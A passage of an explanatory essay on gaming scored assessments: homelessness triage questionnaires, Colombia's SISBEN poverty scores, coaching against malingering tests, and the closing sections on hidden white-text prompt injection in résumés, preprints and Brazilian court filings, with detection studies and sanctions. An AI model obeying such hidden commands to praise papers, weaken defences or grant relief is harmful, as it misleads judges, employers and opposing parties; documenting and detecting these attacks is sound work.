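A person could also gain a point by mistake. One question asks whether they would be interested in a housing programme for people with HIV or AIDS, and a yes counts towards physical health. Workers in Minnesota reported that some people said yes because they were willing to live anywhere. One respondent, a homeowner with a college degree, scored 8 on the test, enough for an assessment for permanent supportive housing.

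### The client's word against the file

The developers had decided from the start to rely on what people said. Community Solutions and OrgCode Consulting's *VI-SPDAT Manual* (2014) explains that anyone should be able to complete the survey with a homeless person, even without knowing anything about them. An interviewer who doubted the answers was supposed to follow up with the full SPDAT, a longer assessment that also uses documents, observation and, with consent, the views of other professionals.

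The first version included a few things for the interviewer to observe, such as signs of drinking. For phone surveys, the manual turned these into questions, including whether the interviewer would smell alcohol on the person's breath if they were in the same room. Version 2 dropped the observations so that the test would be the same in person and over the phone.

The manual also appeals to conscience. Its sample script warns people that lying to the interviewer is "just being dishonest with yourself". This is a weak deterrent when the lie may lead to a home. Version 3, OrgCode Consulting's *Vulnerability Index* (2020), has interviewers tell people that some answers may need checking against other sources.

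Local services added their own rules. Santa Clara County (2022), in California, lets interviewers remind clients of earlier answers and use other information that the clients have agreed to share. Interviewers must tell the client what information they are using, and if it conflicts with what the client says, they must record the client's answer. The number of hospital stays recorded, for example, can therefore be higher or lower than the number in the client's file.

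There is one exception. If the client denies any mental health or drug problem but the interviewer notices signs of one, such as hallucinations or needle marks, the interviewer can record this with an explanation. But an interviewer who sees no sign of a problem can't change a yes to a no, evidently because the county worries more about people hiding problems than inventing them.

It has two other protections against invented answers. Staff are not allowed to tell clients their scores, which makes it harder to learn which answers raise them. The script also warns that housing programmes will verify eligibility later and may turn down people who didn't answer honestly. This later check covers documented facts such as military service. Many of the answers that earn points, such as having nothing to look forward to, can't be checked against documents, and a programme may have no reason to look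 into them.

### People who score too low

More of the comments from Minnesota describe people hiding their problems than exaggerating them. Some were ashamed. Others had learned that admitting to drug use could get them thrown out of a shelter or lead child protection services to take their children. One respondent compared the assessment to a job interview, because people try to make a good impression, not realising that this lowers their score. Someone who had reviewed files around the state found that many people had not mentioned disabilities that their files clearly showed.

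Workers who knew their clients well were in an awkward position. One case manager described hearing a client say no when the true answer was plainly yes, and not knowing how much guidance was acceptable. Another respondent found that scores changed when they repeated the survey after getting to know the person. Helping a client towards a higher score in this way is also a kind of coaching, but it makes the score more accurate.

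Hiding problems and exaggerating them both put people who know which answers will help them ahead of people who don't, and those who don't know may well include the people in most need. One worker said the tool favoured clients who were willing to disclose information, and that these were not necessarily the most vulnerable.

### Why services moved on

OrgCode announced in December 2020 that it would phase out the VI-SPDAT. *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward* (Moses and Oliva, 2022) gives the company's reasons. Some services were relying on the score alone, although OrgCode had meant it to be one part of the decision, and some had not trained their staff properly. OrgCode also thought that arguments about the tool were distracting people from ending homelessness. At least three studies had found racial disparities in the scores. Moses and Oliva do not list gaming among the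 reasons.

The VI-SPDAT scores also predicted badly, at least for adults in Los Angeles. In *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement*, Rice, Milburn and colleagues (2023) compared the scores with county records of later events, including jail, hospital stays, psychiatric holds and death. The scores were not much better than random guesses at identifying who would suffer such events. Black and Latino clients generally got lower scores than white clients even when they were at greater risk. Exaggeration, concealment and badly chosen questions could all have contributed, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

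Rice and colleagues designed a replacement with 19 questions and weights that best predicted those later events. By their measures, it was 11% more accurate and had much less racial bias. They worked with homeless people and service providers to make the wording less upsetting, and they advise against using the tool at a first meeting, when people have little reason to trust the interviewer. These changes should help people who would otherwise hide their problems, but they do little to stop exaggeration. The new weights are also based on answers people gave under the old scoring, so the weights could become less accurate if people learn which answers now count.

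The new tool also has no minimum score for housing help, so the fourth or eighth point no longer matters more than any other, though each extra point still moves someone up the list. Colombia's experience shows how much a fixed threshold can matter.

### A pamphlet in Colombia

In the early 1990s the Colombian government wanted to direct more of its spending to the poor. It created SISBEN to measure long-term living conditions, so that one bad month would not make a family look poor. Local officials sent interviewers door to door in poorer neighbourhoods to ask about housing, utilities, schooling, income and who lived in the home. A computer program turned the answers into a score from 0, the poorest, to 100. Families in towns and cities qualified for subsidised health insurance if they scored 47 or less.

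SISBEN checked applicants more closely than the VI-SPDAT did. Interviewers visited the home and could see what it was made of, and families had to show identity cards, birth certificates or similar documents. Some people reportedly got around these checks by hiding possessions or borrowing children for the day.

The economists Camacho and Conover (2011) found in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* that a much larger problem came from the officials who ran the survey. A longer, earlier draft (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examines records collected between 1994 and 2003 on about 18 million people in towns and cities.

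At first, many people thought that having the interview was enough to qualify. Local politicians took advantage of this by arranging many more interviews before elections, which was self-serving but not necessarily corrupt. Some time after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the scoring formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, many more people were recorded at the threshold of 47 or just below it than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years.

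Camacho and Conover found no jump at 47 when they applied the same formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had anything to gain from a low score. The jump therefore doesn't reflect how poverty is naturally distributed, and the recession of 1999 is unlikely to have caused it. The formula didn't cause it either. When they worked through about 16 billion possible combinations of answers, the number of combinations leading to each score changed smoothly around 47.

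Local offices had the scoring program before the pamphlet arrived, so officials could have tried different answers until the score fell below 47. If they did, the records from before 1998 show no clear trace of it. Knowing the formula made it much easier to find answers that gave a low enough score, and by then voters had learned that they needed a low score as well as an interview.

### The people who entered the data

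Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, and most matched the recorded scores. So cheaters had usually changed the answers and let the program calculate the score. This is harder to detect than entering a false score, because each record looks correct.

The records were less convincing when compared with one another. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. The records listed them as living in different neighbourhoods but having the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and all of them scored 31. The same supervisor, coordinator and data entry person were named for all of them. The applicants probably didn't arrange this by themselves.

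About 415,000 people across the country had suspiciously similar answers, and 91% of their interviews took place after 1997. In this group, 97% scored below the threshold, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 household survey. A few offices even recorded scores that the formula could not produce.

Camacho and Conover roughly estimated that three million people had their scores changed, in a country of about 40 million. That was equivalent to a third of the number who should have qualified, and the changes cost about 7% of the health and social security budget. The total rests on a comparison with household surveys, so it is much less certain than the jump itself.

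The likely motive was votes. The jump was larger where the previous election for mayor had been close, but only in the six months before the next election. The effect was modest, with the jump growing by about 0.18 standard deviations for each extra standard deviation of competition. Mayors couldn't serve two terms in a row, but they could still help their party or run for another office. Places with more newspaper readers and community organisations had slightly smaller jumps, perhaps because officials there were more afraid of getting caught.

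None of this rules out lying by applicants. Camacho and Conover looked mainly for manipulation by officials, and their evidence about applicants is anecdotal. They also accept that some people with altered scores may have been in need, in which case the formula was at fault. But the officials had no obvious reason to choose the neediest, and the money spent on their supporters could have paid for more help for families whose true scores were below 47.

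Colombia introduced a new questionnaire in 2003, kept its formula secret and restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Bottia and colleagues that documents manipulation by individuals in this second survey, so secrecy did not end the problem. Secrecy also gives little protection against an official who knows the formula or can try out answers in the scoring program. Court staff who prepare the file for an AI judge would pose a similar risk, and checking the parties' submissions would not reveal manipulation by staff.

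### Lying, coaching and informed answering

Lying means giving an answer one believes to be false, as the family with a borrowed child did, and it doesn't require a coach. Coaching may or may not involve lying, depending on what the coach teaches. The worker in Minnesota didn't report what the man in the shelter told the other two. The man may have told them to invent hospital visits, or he may have explained that being told to move along by an officer counts as contact with the police.

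If he explained what counts and they then answered truthfully, their answers were informed, because they understood the question and what might follow from their answer. A defendant who learns about the Fifth Amendment and then declines to discuss drugs is also giving an informed response, even though the court gets less information.

Having the questions explained can raise a person's score without making them any more vulnerable, so in the strict sense it is gaming. But the new score is more accurate, much as a credit score can become more accurate when a borrower adds a record of phone bills. The unfairness arises because housing is scarce, and a person with a friend to explain the questions may move ahead of someone who needs a home just as much.

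Services could give everyone the same explanation, but they would have to choose what to include. One respondent in Minnesota pointed out that telling clients referrals go to the people with the most points encourages them to give answers that earn points. An interviewer can explain what counts as contact with the police without saying that the fourth contact earns a point.

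## Lawyers, coached claimants and psychological tests

A homeless person who wanted to know how the VI-SPDAT worked had to ask around, but someone who sues over an injury can ask a lawyer. Lawyers who handle many such cases learn which tests to expect.

Suppose a lorry hits a car, and its driver sues for lasting depression and memory trouble. The lorry firm's insurer can have a psychologist examine the driver, usually with standardised tests. Worse symptoms can mean more compensation, so the driver has a reason to exaggerate. Psychologists use the term malingering for faking or exaggerating symptoms to get an outside reward such as money. At one forensic psychiatry practice in Kentucky, where most people came about head injuries or workers' compensation, 317 of 1,300 failed at least three of the tests that check for malingering.

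### Symptoms that patients don't have

The most heavily researched test for faked mental illness is the MMPI-2, a long personality questionnaire of true-or-false statements. Like COMPAS, it contains validity scales. *Detection of Feigned Mental Disorders* (Rogers, Sewell and colleagues, 2003) explains that several of them count the rare symptoms a person reports. Publishers keep the real items secret, so this example is invented: "I only feel sad when I am sitting down." It sounds like depression, but hardly any depressed person would agree with it. Someone faking depression doesn't know that and may well tick "true".

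One odd answer means little, since people misread questions and a few do have strange symptoms. The psychologist therefore counts the odd answers and compares the total with a cut-off. A coach tries to lower this count, which is a proxy for dishonesty.

The oldest of these scales, F, has 60 items. Its makers chose answers that were rare among presumably healthy people, which was a mistake, because some of them are fairly common among the ill. A quarter of people in clinical samples give 15 or more of the F answers. Studies have proposed cut-offs for F ranging from 8 to 29. A newer scale, Fp, has 27 items with answers that genuine psychiatric patients rarely give, so ill people are less likely to be misclassified as lying.

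### Moving the cut-off

Suppose 1,000 claimants take an invented 30-item scale of this kind. Of these, 250 are faking and 750 are genuine patients.

| Odd answers needed to be flagged | Fakers caught | Fakers missed | Patients wrongly flagged | Share of flagged people who are faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 225 | 25 | 150 | 60% |
| 9 or more | 175 | 75 | 45 | 80% |
| 12 or more | 100 | 150 | 15 | 87% |

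No cut-off can catch every faker without also flagging some genuine patients, because some patients give more odd answers than some fakers do. A wrongly flagged patient may lose a deserved claim and be called a liar in court. Psychologists therefore usually try to flag no more than 10% of genuine patients, and accept that they will miss some fakers. Many also want to see a person fail at least two tests before drawing a conclusion.

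Now suppose that lawyers tell the fakers to hold back, and each gives three fewer odd answers. A cut-off of 9 then catches only the 100 who would otherwise have scored 12 or more. The psychologist can catch 175 again by lowering the cut-off to 6, but this raises the number of genuine patients flagged from 45 to 150. Coaching dishonest claimants can therefore increase the number of honest claimants who are wrongly flagged.

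### What lawyers tell their clients

In 1995 Wetter and Corrigan published a survey of lawyers and law students on briefing clients about psychological tests. According to *The Effects of Coaching on the Sensitivity and Specificity of Malingering Measures* (Suhr and Gunstad, 2000), 47–48% of the lawyers believed they should give clients specific information about the tests, including the validity measures.

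A later survey covered what lawyers actually did, which may differ from what they approve of. In *Practices in Forensic Neuropsychology*, Essig, Mittenberg and colleagues (2001) questioned members of a trial lawyers' association and of a neuropsychologists' academy. The lawyers typically spent up to an hour preparing a client for an evaluation, and commonly covered the content of the tests, the symptoms of brain injury and how psychologists detect malingering.

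That survey is 25 years old, but the American Board of Professional Psychology's *Protecting Test Secure Information* (2024), an article by Sweet, Boone and Beattey, cites a 2020 survey by Spengler and colleagues as further evidence that lawyers are willing to coach.

Individual cases of coaching seldom come to light. The neuropsychologist James Youngjohn published one in 1995 under the title *Confirmed Attorney Coaching Prior to Neuropsychological Examination*, and the word "confirmed" suggests that proof was unusual. A psychologist can't simply ask the claimant, because conversations between lawyers and clients are normally confidential. SPA Exchange (2010), the newsletter of the Society for Personality Assessment, discussed whether asking about coaching intrudes on attorney-client privilege.

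### Where preparation ends under the professional rules

The American Bar Association's *The Ethics of Witness Preparation* (2023) treats a lawyer's failure to prepare a witness as a breach of professional ethics in many situations. Lawyers may explain the procedure, go through likely questions, recommend suitable clothes and suggest words that make the witness's meaning clearer. Under the association's model rules, they may not advise or help a witness to testify falsely (Rule 3.4(b)), help a client commit a crime (Rule 1.2(d)) or knowingly offer false evidence (Rule 3.3). Each state has its own version of these rules.

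The line can depend on a few words. A lawyer may tell a witness that "I do not recall" is an acceptable answer if it is true, but may not say "The less you recall the better." The opinion opens with a scene from the television series *Deadwood*, in which a lawyer visits a client who has shot a man in front of witnesses. The lawyer asks whether the dead man had ever killed a brother of the client's, but never tells the client to lie.

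The opinion is about testimony, and a claimant filling in a psychologist's questionnaire isn't testifying. But a lawyer who told the claimant to invent symptoms would probably still break several of the same rules, because the answers will become evidence. It is harder to object to a lawyer who says that the test catches people who exaggerate, so the client should answer truthfully and not overdo it. This advice is accurate and could help an honest claimant who tends to exaggerate give better answers, but it also seems to be some of the best advice a faker can get.

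### Learning about the illness or the detector

Researchers usually study coaching by asking healthy people to fake an illness. They coach some of these people, then compare the scores of coached and uncoached fakers with those of people who answer honestly.

Palo Alto University's *You Can't Pull a Fast One on the MMPI-2* summarises a meta-analysis by Aparcero, Picard and colleagues (2021), which pooled the results of 99 studies covering 19,536 people. Some of the studies taught fakers about the illness. Others taught them that the test contained validity scales and how to avoid setting them off.

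Aparcero and colleagues measured how well each scale separated fakers from honest respondents using an effect size, g, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations. Coaching about the illness made no measurable difference. Coaching about detection reduced the effect size of F by about 40%, to 1.19, and that of Fp by about 10%, to 1.29. Without coaching about detection, the effect sizes must therefore have been about 2.0 for F and 1.4 for Fp, and they should be much the same for people coached only about the illness.

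These numbers can be turned into rough detection rates by assuming that both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width and that the psychologist sets the cut-off to flag 10% of honest people. F would then catch about 76% of uncoached fakers but only 46% of those coached about detection. For Fp, the rates would be 56% and 50%. Aparcero and colleagues conclude that the MMPI-2 remains useful, and it does separate the groups on average, but on these assumptions about half of the fakers coached about detection would get past each scale. They advise psychologists who suspect faking to weigh interviews and other sources as well.

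The FBS did worst of the scales. Its makers had built it from items that personal injury malingerers often endorse, so it was the one aimed most directly at people like the driver.

### Five ways to fake a car accident

A Spanish experiment distinguished more finely between kinds of coaching. Puente-López, Pina and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Different Forms of Coaching on the Structured Inventory*, used the SIMS, a questionnaire with 75 true-or-false items about unlikely symptoms. They asked 224 students to imagine that they had developed anxiety and depression after a traffic accident and had largely recovered, but still wanted compensation. Each group of 44 or 45 students received different help. For comparison, 58 real patients with such symptoms took the same tests.

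| What the group was told | Average depression score | Flagged by SIMS (over 14) | Flagged by SIMS (over 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story only | 23.7 | 89% | 78% |
| Typical symptoms | 22.5 | 98% | 89% |
| A warning not to overdo it | 16.8 | 82% | 59% |
| Symptoms and the warning | 15.1 | 80% | 69% |
| How validity tests work | 6.9 | 78% | 58% |
| Real patients | 20.9 | 17% | 10% |

The students who had learned about the symptoms were the easiest to catch. The lower cut-off missed only one of the 45, compared with five of those who knew only the story. A difference of four people could be due to chance, but the result gives no sign that learning about the symptoms helped.

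A bare warning worked almost as well as a detailed lesson in how such tests work. With about 45 people in each group, the difference between 59% and 58% is negligible. The warned students were told not to exaggerate because an expert might notice, which is close to what a careful lawyer might say to every client. Youngjohn, Lees-Haley and Binder (1999), in *Warning Malingerers Produces More Sophisticated Malingering*, had already argued that psychologists shouldn't give such warnings either. They found that warnings don't stop faking but make it more believable.

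The way the scales work probably explains this. They count the symptoms a person claims that depressed people don't usually have, and lists of real symptoms leave these out. Puente-López and colleagues suggest that such a list draws fakers' attention to matching items without making them any less inclined to exaggerate. A warning makes fakers say yes to fewer items, which lowers their score even if they don't know which items are the traps.

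Holding back weakens the claim, though. The students who knew how validity tests work scored 6.9 on a depression scale that runs from 0 to 63, while the real patients scored 20.9. The students were better at escaping detection partly because they had stopped claiming to be very depressed, but someone faking depression for a lawsuit needs to look both honest and ill. The study reports mainly group averages and detection rates, so it doesn't show how many students managed both.

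As in the invented example, lowering the cut-off caught more of the best-coached group (35 instead of 26). But it also wrongly flagged ten real patients instead of six.

### Memory tests that are easier than they look

Claimants who say they have a brain injury usually also take tests of effort. A typical one looks like a hard memory test but is so easy that people with real brain damage do well on it. Someone who does badly is probably not trying. If each of 40 questions offers two choices, a person who remembers nothing will get about 20 right by guessing. The chance of guessing ten or fewer correctly is about one in 900, so such a low score suggests that the person knew the answers and avoided them.

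This method depends on the claimant believing that the test is hard. Anyone who knows that it is easy can pass it by answering normally and then fake poor memory on the other tests. *The vulnerability to coaching across measures of malingering* (Brennan, 2007) compared 14 measures and found that coached fakers did significantly better than uncoached ones on 7 of them.

Coaching doesn't always help. Springman and Vandenberg (2009), in *Effects of Test-Strategy Coaching on Measures of Competency to Stand Trial*, asked some students to pretend they were mentally unfit to take part in their own trial, and gave some of these fakers tips on avoiding detection. The coached and uncoached fakers did not differ on the measures of competence or on the scales for detecting malingering, both of which distinguished fakers from honest students. But with only 92 students across three groups, the study could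 easily have missed a modest effect.

The newest edition of the personality questionnaire, the MMPI-3, also held up in an experiment with 304 students who faked either depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. About half were coached on both the symptoms and the validity scales, which made no apparent difference. Because they were coached on both, the experiment doesn't show what effect either kind of coaching would have had alone. It did suggest that cut-offs lower than those in the manual might work better.

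On balance, knowing about the detector helps a faker more than knowing about the illness. The meta-analysis and the SIMS study both support this, and I know of no result among these experiments that shows the opposite. The benefit of knowing about the detector varies widely from test to test.

### Students are not claimants

Almost all of this evidence comes from people pretending to be claimants. In the SIMS study, the average age was 20 to 23 in the student groups and 41 among the patients. Students who faked properly earned an extra point on a course grade. A real claimant may gain years of income, and so has much more reason to study for the test.

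Real claimants have usually had a real accident, and many of them exaggerate symptoms they have or used to have rather than invent new ones. That may make them harder to catch than a healthy student. But they may also be nervous, or exaggerate too much because of a grievance, which could make them easier to catch. Nobody knows which effect is stronger. Researchers can't easily find out from real cases, because a claimant whose coaching worked looks the same in the records as an honest one.

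Effect sizes also depend on the comparison group. Rogers and colleagues found an average effect size of 4.05 for F when studies compared fakers with healthy people, but 2.21 when they compared them with patients. A court needs to tell fakers from patients. The meta-analysis of coaching included both kinds of comparison, so its figures may somewhat overstate how well the tests separate those two groups.

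### Why the questions are secret

Psychologists can't replace a test overnight, as Google can its ranking formula, because they have to try new items on large numbers of patients and healthy people to learn what a normal score is. The American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology notes in a handout for practitioners (AACN (2025)) that this takes years and costs a lot, and that effort tests are especially vulnerable because claimants have a strong incentive to seek coaching.

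Psychologists therefore try to keep test questions and scoring instructions from everyone outside the profession, including lawyers. Sweet and colleagues point out that lawyers take the same view of their own exams. The organisations behind the American bar exam and the law school admission test insist on secrecy.

In court, however, secrecy conflicts with the right to challenge evidence. *Preserving Due Process* (2025), a reply by the forensic psychologists Mikesell, Frederick and Otto, describes a California case, *Randy's Trucking*. A neuropsychologist working for the defence refused to give the plaintiffs' lawyer the test data and a recording of the examination, even though the trial judge had offered a protective order forbidding the lawyer to pass them on. An appeal court upheld the judge in 2023, reasoning that the lawyer couldn't properly cross-examine the expert without seeing the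 basis for the opinion. A party who loses before an AI judge could make a similar argument for seeing how the system works.

*Psychology's Testing Enterprise Deserves Better* (2025), by Boone and Sweet, answers that a lawyer can fully obey a protective order and still remember the questions when the next client comes in. Boone and Sweet also worry about the number of orders. If half of the 1,677 neuropsychologists in one survey do court work, and each releases test material ten times a year, there would be more than 8,000 protective orders a year for the same few tests. The figure of ten is Boone and Sweet's own assumption.

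Mikesell and colleagues say there is no evidence that disclosure under a protective order has ever ruined a test. This is weaker than it sounds, because successful coaching leaves little trace. Boone and Sweet cite studies in which the original cut-offs of two effort tests caught fewer fakers than they used to. Leaks could explain the decline, but the later studies may have included different kinds of patients. Even if the tests did leak, the decline doesn't show that lawyers were the source.

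Psychologists remain divided over who should see test material. In November 2024 the American Academy of Forensic Psychology's *Balancing Test Security and Discovery Rules in Forensic Psychological Practice* said it is ethical to hand over the material when a court requires it, provided that a protective order or similar measure prevents publication. Members had approved this position by 182 votes to 3. Three months later, the American Psychological Association's council passed a resolution that favours sharing the material only with other psychologists and properly trained experts, as Cashel and Hupp report in *Update from SCCAP Representatives to APA Council*. This would protect the tests better, and a trained expert is more likely than a lawyer to spot a scoring mistake, but a claimant would have to pay for an expert to check whether the other side's expert was right.

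Effort tests are also getting harder to keep secret. In *Does generative artificial intelligence pose a risk to performance validity test security?* (2024), Lavigne, Rios and Davis asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini) about these tests in 2023 and 2024, and rated 17–31% of the 2024 answers as a moderate or high threat to test security. The chatbots objected when asked how to fake, more firmly in 2024 than in 2023, but a claimant can ask how the tests work without mentioning faking. Today's chatbots are far more capable and probably have more information about the tests.

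Some methods depend less on secrecy than others. An effort test is useless once the claimant knows it is easy, but a faker who knows exactly how Fp works still has to guess which symptoms real patients don't have. That may be why coaching weakened Fp so little.

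## Hidden text in résumés, research papers and court filings

A coached claimant has to answer the psychologist's questions in person, whereas somebody who submits a document to a machine can hide instructions in it. A hidden instruction is text that the machine reads but a human reader cannot see, meant to steer the machine's output. The florist who hid "cheap flowers" in white text only gave a search engine more words to count. A language model can follow instructions, so people can also use hidden text to tell it what to conclude.

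This is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the document together, as text. If a court asks a model to summarise a filing, the model has to tell the request and the filing apart. *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Harris Beach Murtha, reports that one judge described this as a single stream of text with no wall between the two parts. Developers train models to treat the filing only as material to assess, but the training is imperfect, and a model may still follow a sentence in the filing that is worded like an order. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

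### Keywords that only a machine reads

The best count of hidden text comes from job applications. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Of these, 83,277 came from a product that matches applicants with jobs and span July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from applicant-tracking systems and go back to July 2019.

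They built two detectors. The first uses simple rules to find text that a person could hardly see, then has a language model judge whether somebody hid it on purpose. The second gives a model images of the pages and the text extracted from the file, and asks which text is missing from the images. They ran both on 62,029 résumés and checked some of the results by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed as deliberate |
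|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| First detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Second detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The first detector's false alarms were mostly decorative text and leftovers from document templates. The second sometimes flagged plainly visible text as hidden. Zhang and colleagues used the first for the full count because running it on everything cost about $20, while the second would have cost $2,680.

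It flagged 2,030 résumés, 1.19% of the newer dataset and 0.91% of the older one. Going by the hand check, about one in seven of these was a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call 1% a lower bound, because the detector must also have missed some. They found no misses in a sample of 100, but a sample that small is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%, or some 1,800 of the 61,151 résumés that neither detector flagged. The true rate could therefore be slightly below 1% or several times higher.

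The trend is less alarming than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, but in the older dataset the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The rate in the newer dataset also fell, from about 1.5% to 1.0%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants have become warier of getting caught. They estimate that the number of such résumés is still growing, but only because people are sending more applications.

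More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained only hidden keywords, such as lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advert. Only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400 of those studied, contained a command to the screening system. Most of the flagged applicants were doing what the florist did, and some were doing it in 2019, before language models screened many applications. Zhang and colleagues think keywords may work better because many systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, and a command gets lost in the process. Commands made up a larger share of flagged résumés in the newer dataset (9.5%, against 4.3% in the older one), so they may be becoming more common.

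Zhang and colleagues tried three existing detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. The two detectors that look for commands caught seven and five of the 100. The third caught 87, but it also flagged nearly all the résumés without hidden text. A court that screened filings only for commands would likewise miss a hidden paragraph of ordinary legal argument.

Some of the hidden keywords may have been true. An applicant who knows a programming language and hides its name in the margin may get a more accurate score, though the employer can't see the claim to ask about it. The study did not check whether the keywords were true. It had no data on hiring decisions, so it counts attempts, whether or not they helped anybody get an interview. The work was done with hireEZ, which now uses both detectors in its products.

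### Traps for lazy reviewers

In July 2025, journalists found that researchers had also hidden text in more than a dozen preprints, telling any AI tool that read the paper to review it favourably. Preprints are papers that authors post online, often while a journal or conference is still reviewing them. Zhang and colleagues mention the incident as one of the few real attacks documented before their own study.

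Some authors defended the instructions as traps for lazy reviewers. Many conferences forbid reviewers to give papers to a chatbot, and hidden text doesn't affect reviewers who obey that rule. The defense is a fair criticism of the reviewers, but it doesn't explain why the instructions asked for praise. A hidden request to include some odd phrase in the review would be enough to catch a reviewer using AI. A request for praise wouldn't expose the reviewer unless somebody got suspicious, and until then the author would have a good review.

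The organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, rejected the excuse. They had banned reviewers from writing reviews with language models, but they still called it scientific misconduct to hide a prompt to get a favourable review.

### A labour claim in Parauapebas

A court in Parauapebas, a city in the Brazilian state of Pará, imposed the first known penalty for hidden text in a court filing. A worker had sued for unpaid overtime, severance and hazard pay. According to an article published by OAB-MT, a state branch of the Brazilian bar, the claim was worth R$842,500.87 and the court ruled on 12 May 2026.

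Brazil's labour courts use a generative AI tool called Galileu, which helps judges and their staff draft rulings (Marques, *Prompt injection*). That makes it a drafting assistant, the most common form of AI judge. Zeller reports in *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing* that Galileu flagged white text on a white background while a judge was using it to review a worker's petition. The text was an instruction to any AI system to contest the petition only superficially and not to challenge the documents, whatever other commands it received. Galileu automatically refused to process the passage, according to the Brazilian news site G1, which Zeller cites.

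The court found that the worker's two lawyers had meant to make an AI system produce either a weak defence or a biased draft judgment. It treated the hidden text as an affront to the dignity of justice, relying on the duty of good faith in Brazil's civil procedure code and on another article forbidding obstruction of the court's work. The fine was 10% of the value of the claim, or about R$84,000 (roughly $16,000).

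The lawyers publicly disputed this. Tavares (2026), in *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais*, a report for BBC News Brasil, quotes them as saying that the command was meant to protect their client "from AI itself". They may not have been thinking of the judge. Contesting a petition is the defendant's job, and Elias, Matias Advogados' *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026) describes the text as an attempt to make whatever AI tool handled the case produce a superficial defence. Lawyers who receive a claim now often give it to a chatbot and ask for a reply. But the instruction applied to any system that read the petition, and the lawyers who filed it could easily have foreseen that a labour court's own tool would be one of them.

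Lerer's *When Text Became a Weapon* reports that the employer never filed a response or came to the hearing, and that the court upheld part of the claim by default. There was therefore no defence for the hidden text to weaken, and the worker's partial win is not evidence that it had any effect. None of these accounts mentions an appeal against the fine.

### More cases in Brazil

Other Brazilian courts soon found more hidden commands. In May 2026, a judge in São Paulo state questioned a lawyer about a petition filed in 2025 in a case against a bank. Hidden text in the petition told an AI agent to grant free legal aid and urgent relief and to summon the defendant, so it was plainly addressed to the court. Macia (2026), in *CNJ aprova orientações para combater comandos ocultos à IA em petições*, reports that the state court searched its records and found that the same lawyer had used the same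 command in several cases from the city of Campinas.

In Ibirité, Minas Gerais, all 20 pages of an appeal contained hidden text instructing a chatbot to favour the claimant in any summary. The opposing bank's law firm noticed the text and told the judge.

The practice reached Brazil's Supreme Court in September. The first case detected there involved a public servant who had lost a post after a dispute over racial quotas (Macia, 2026, *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*). A second was detected within days (Pontes, 2026, *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*).

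| Court | What the hidden text asked for | Who found it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour court, Parauapebas | A superficial reply to the claim | The court's AI tool | About R$84,000 |
| State court, Campinas | Approval of the claimant's first requests | The state court, using AI tools | Ten minimum wages (R$16,210) |
| State court, Ibirité | Summaries in the claimant's favour | The bank's law firm | About R$8,100 |
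| Supreme Court, first case | Success for the appeal, with reasons | The court's technology office | R$3,242 proposed by two justices |
| Supreme Court, second case | Refusal of all commands | The court's technical staff | R$5,000 |

The first Supreme Court case resembles the résumés. The lawyer had hidden the result he wanted and two identical passages, totalling more than 400 words, arguing that the court should hear and grant the appeal. He could have put those arguments in the visible text, where the other side could have answered them. He admitted what he had done, took personal responsibility and said his client hadn't known. He said he had acted out of distress because the lower courts had never dealt with his point. Justice Cristiano Zanin, who was handling the case, said he does not use AI to analyse cases.

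Other lawyers have denied knowing about the text. In the second Supreme Court case, the lawyer said a colleague had written the petition and he had only filed it. The firm in the São Paulo case said many people worked on its documents and that it was investigating. Either account could be true, because a lawyer can read a petition carefully and sign it without seeing white text. A technical note from the Minas Gerais state courts, CIJMG (2026), treats hidden prompts as inherently deliberate and a form of procedural fraud. That seems right about whoever typed the text, but someone else may have signed the document.

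The client can suffer too. Tavares reports that the judge in Ibirité fined the lawyer, but Macia reports that the judge fined the claimant. If Macia is right, the person fined had probably never seen the petition.

The fines vary widely, largely because the Parauapebas court set its fine as a percentage of a big claim. PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026) reports one of the larger fines, R$32,800 for a single lawyer in Paraíba. A fine of R$3,242, about $600, may not deter a lawyer with a valuable case. Losing the right to practise is a more serious threat. Local bar associations have suspended one lawyer in Rondônia (Rondônia Dinâmica, 2026) and two in Paraíba (PB Agora, *Advogados da PB são suspensos por suspeita de tentarem manipular IA*, 2026) while they investigate.

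Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, approved a technical note on hidden prompts on 9 June 2026 and sent it to every court in the country. The note gives guidance and leaves room for binding rules later. In July the state courts of Acre adopted the Minas Gerais note and a federal court's security protocol (CIJAC, *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026*, 2026).

Courts keep finding hidden text when they look for it. The Superior Court of Justice, which sits just below the Supreme Court, opened an internal inquiry in May. *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026) reported in November that the court had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings. A rate like the one for résumés can't be calculated without knowing how many filings the court searched. The growing numbers also don't prove that the practice is spreading, since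 the São Paulo petition was already months old when the court found it.

### White space in Connecticut

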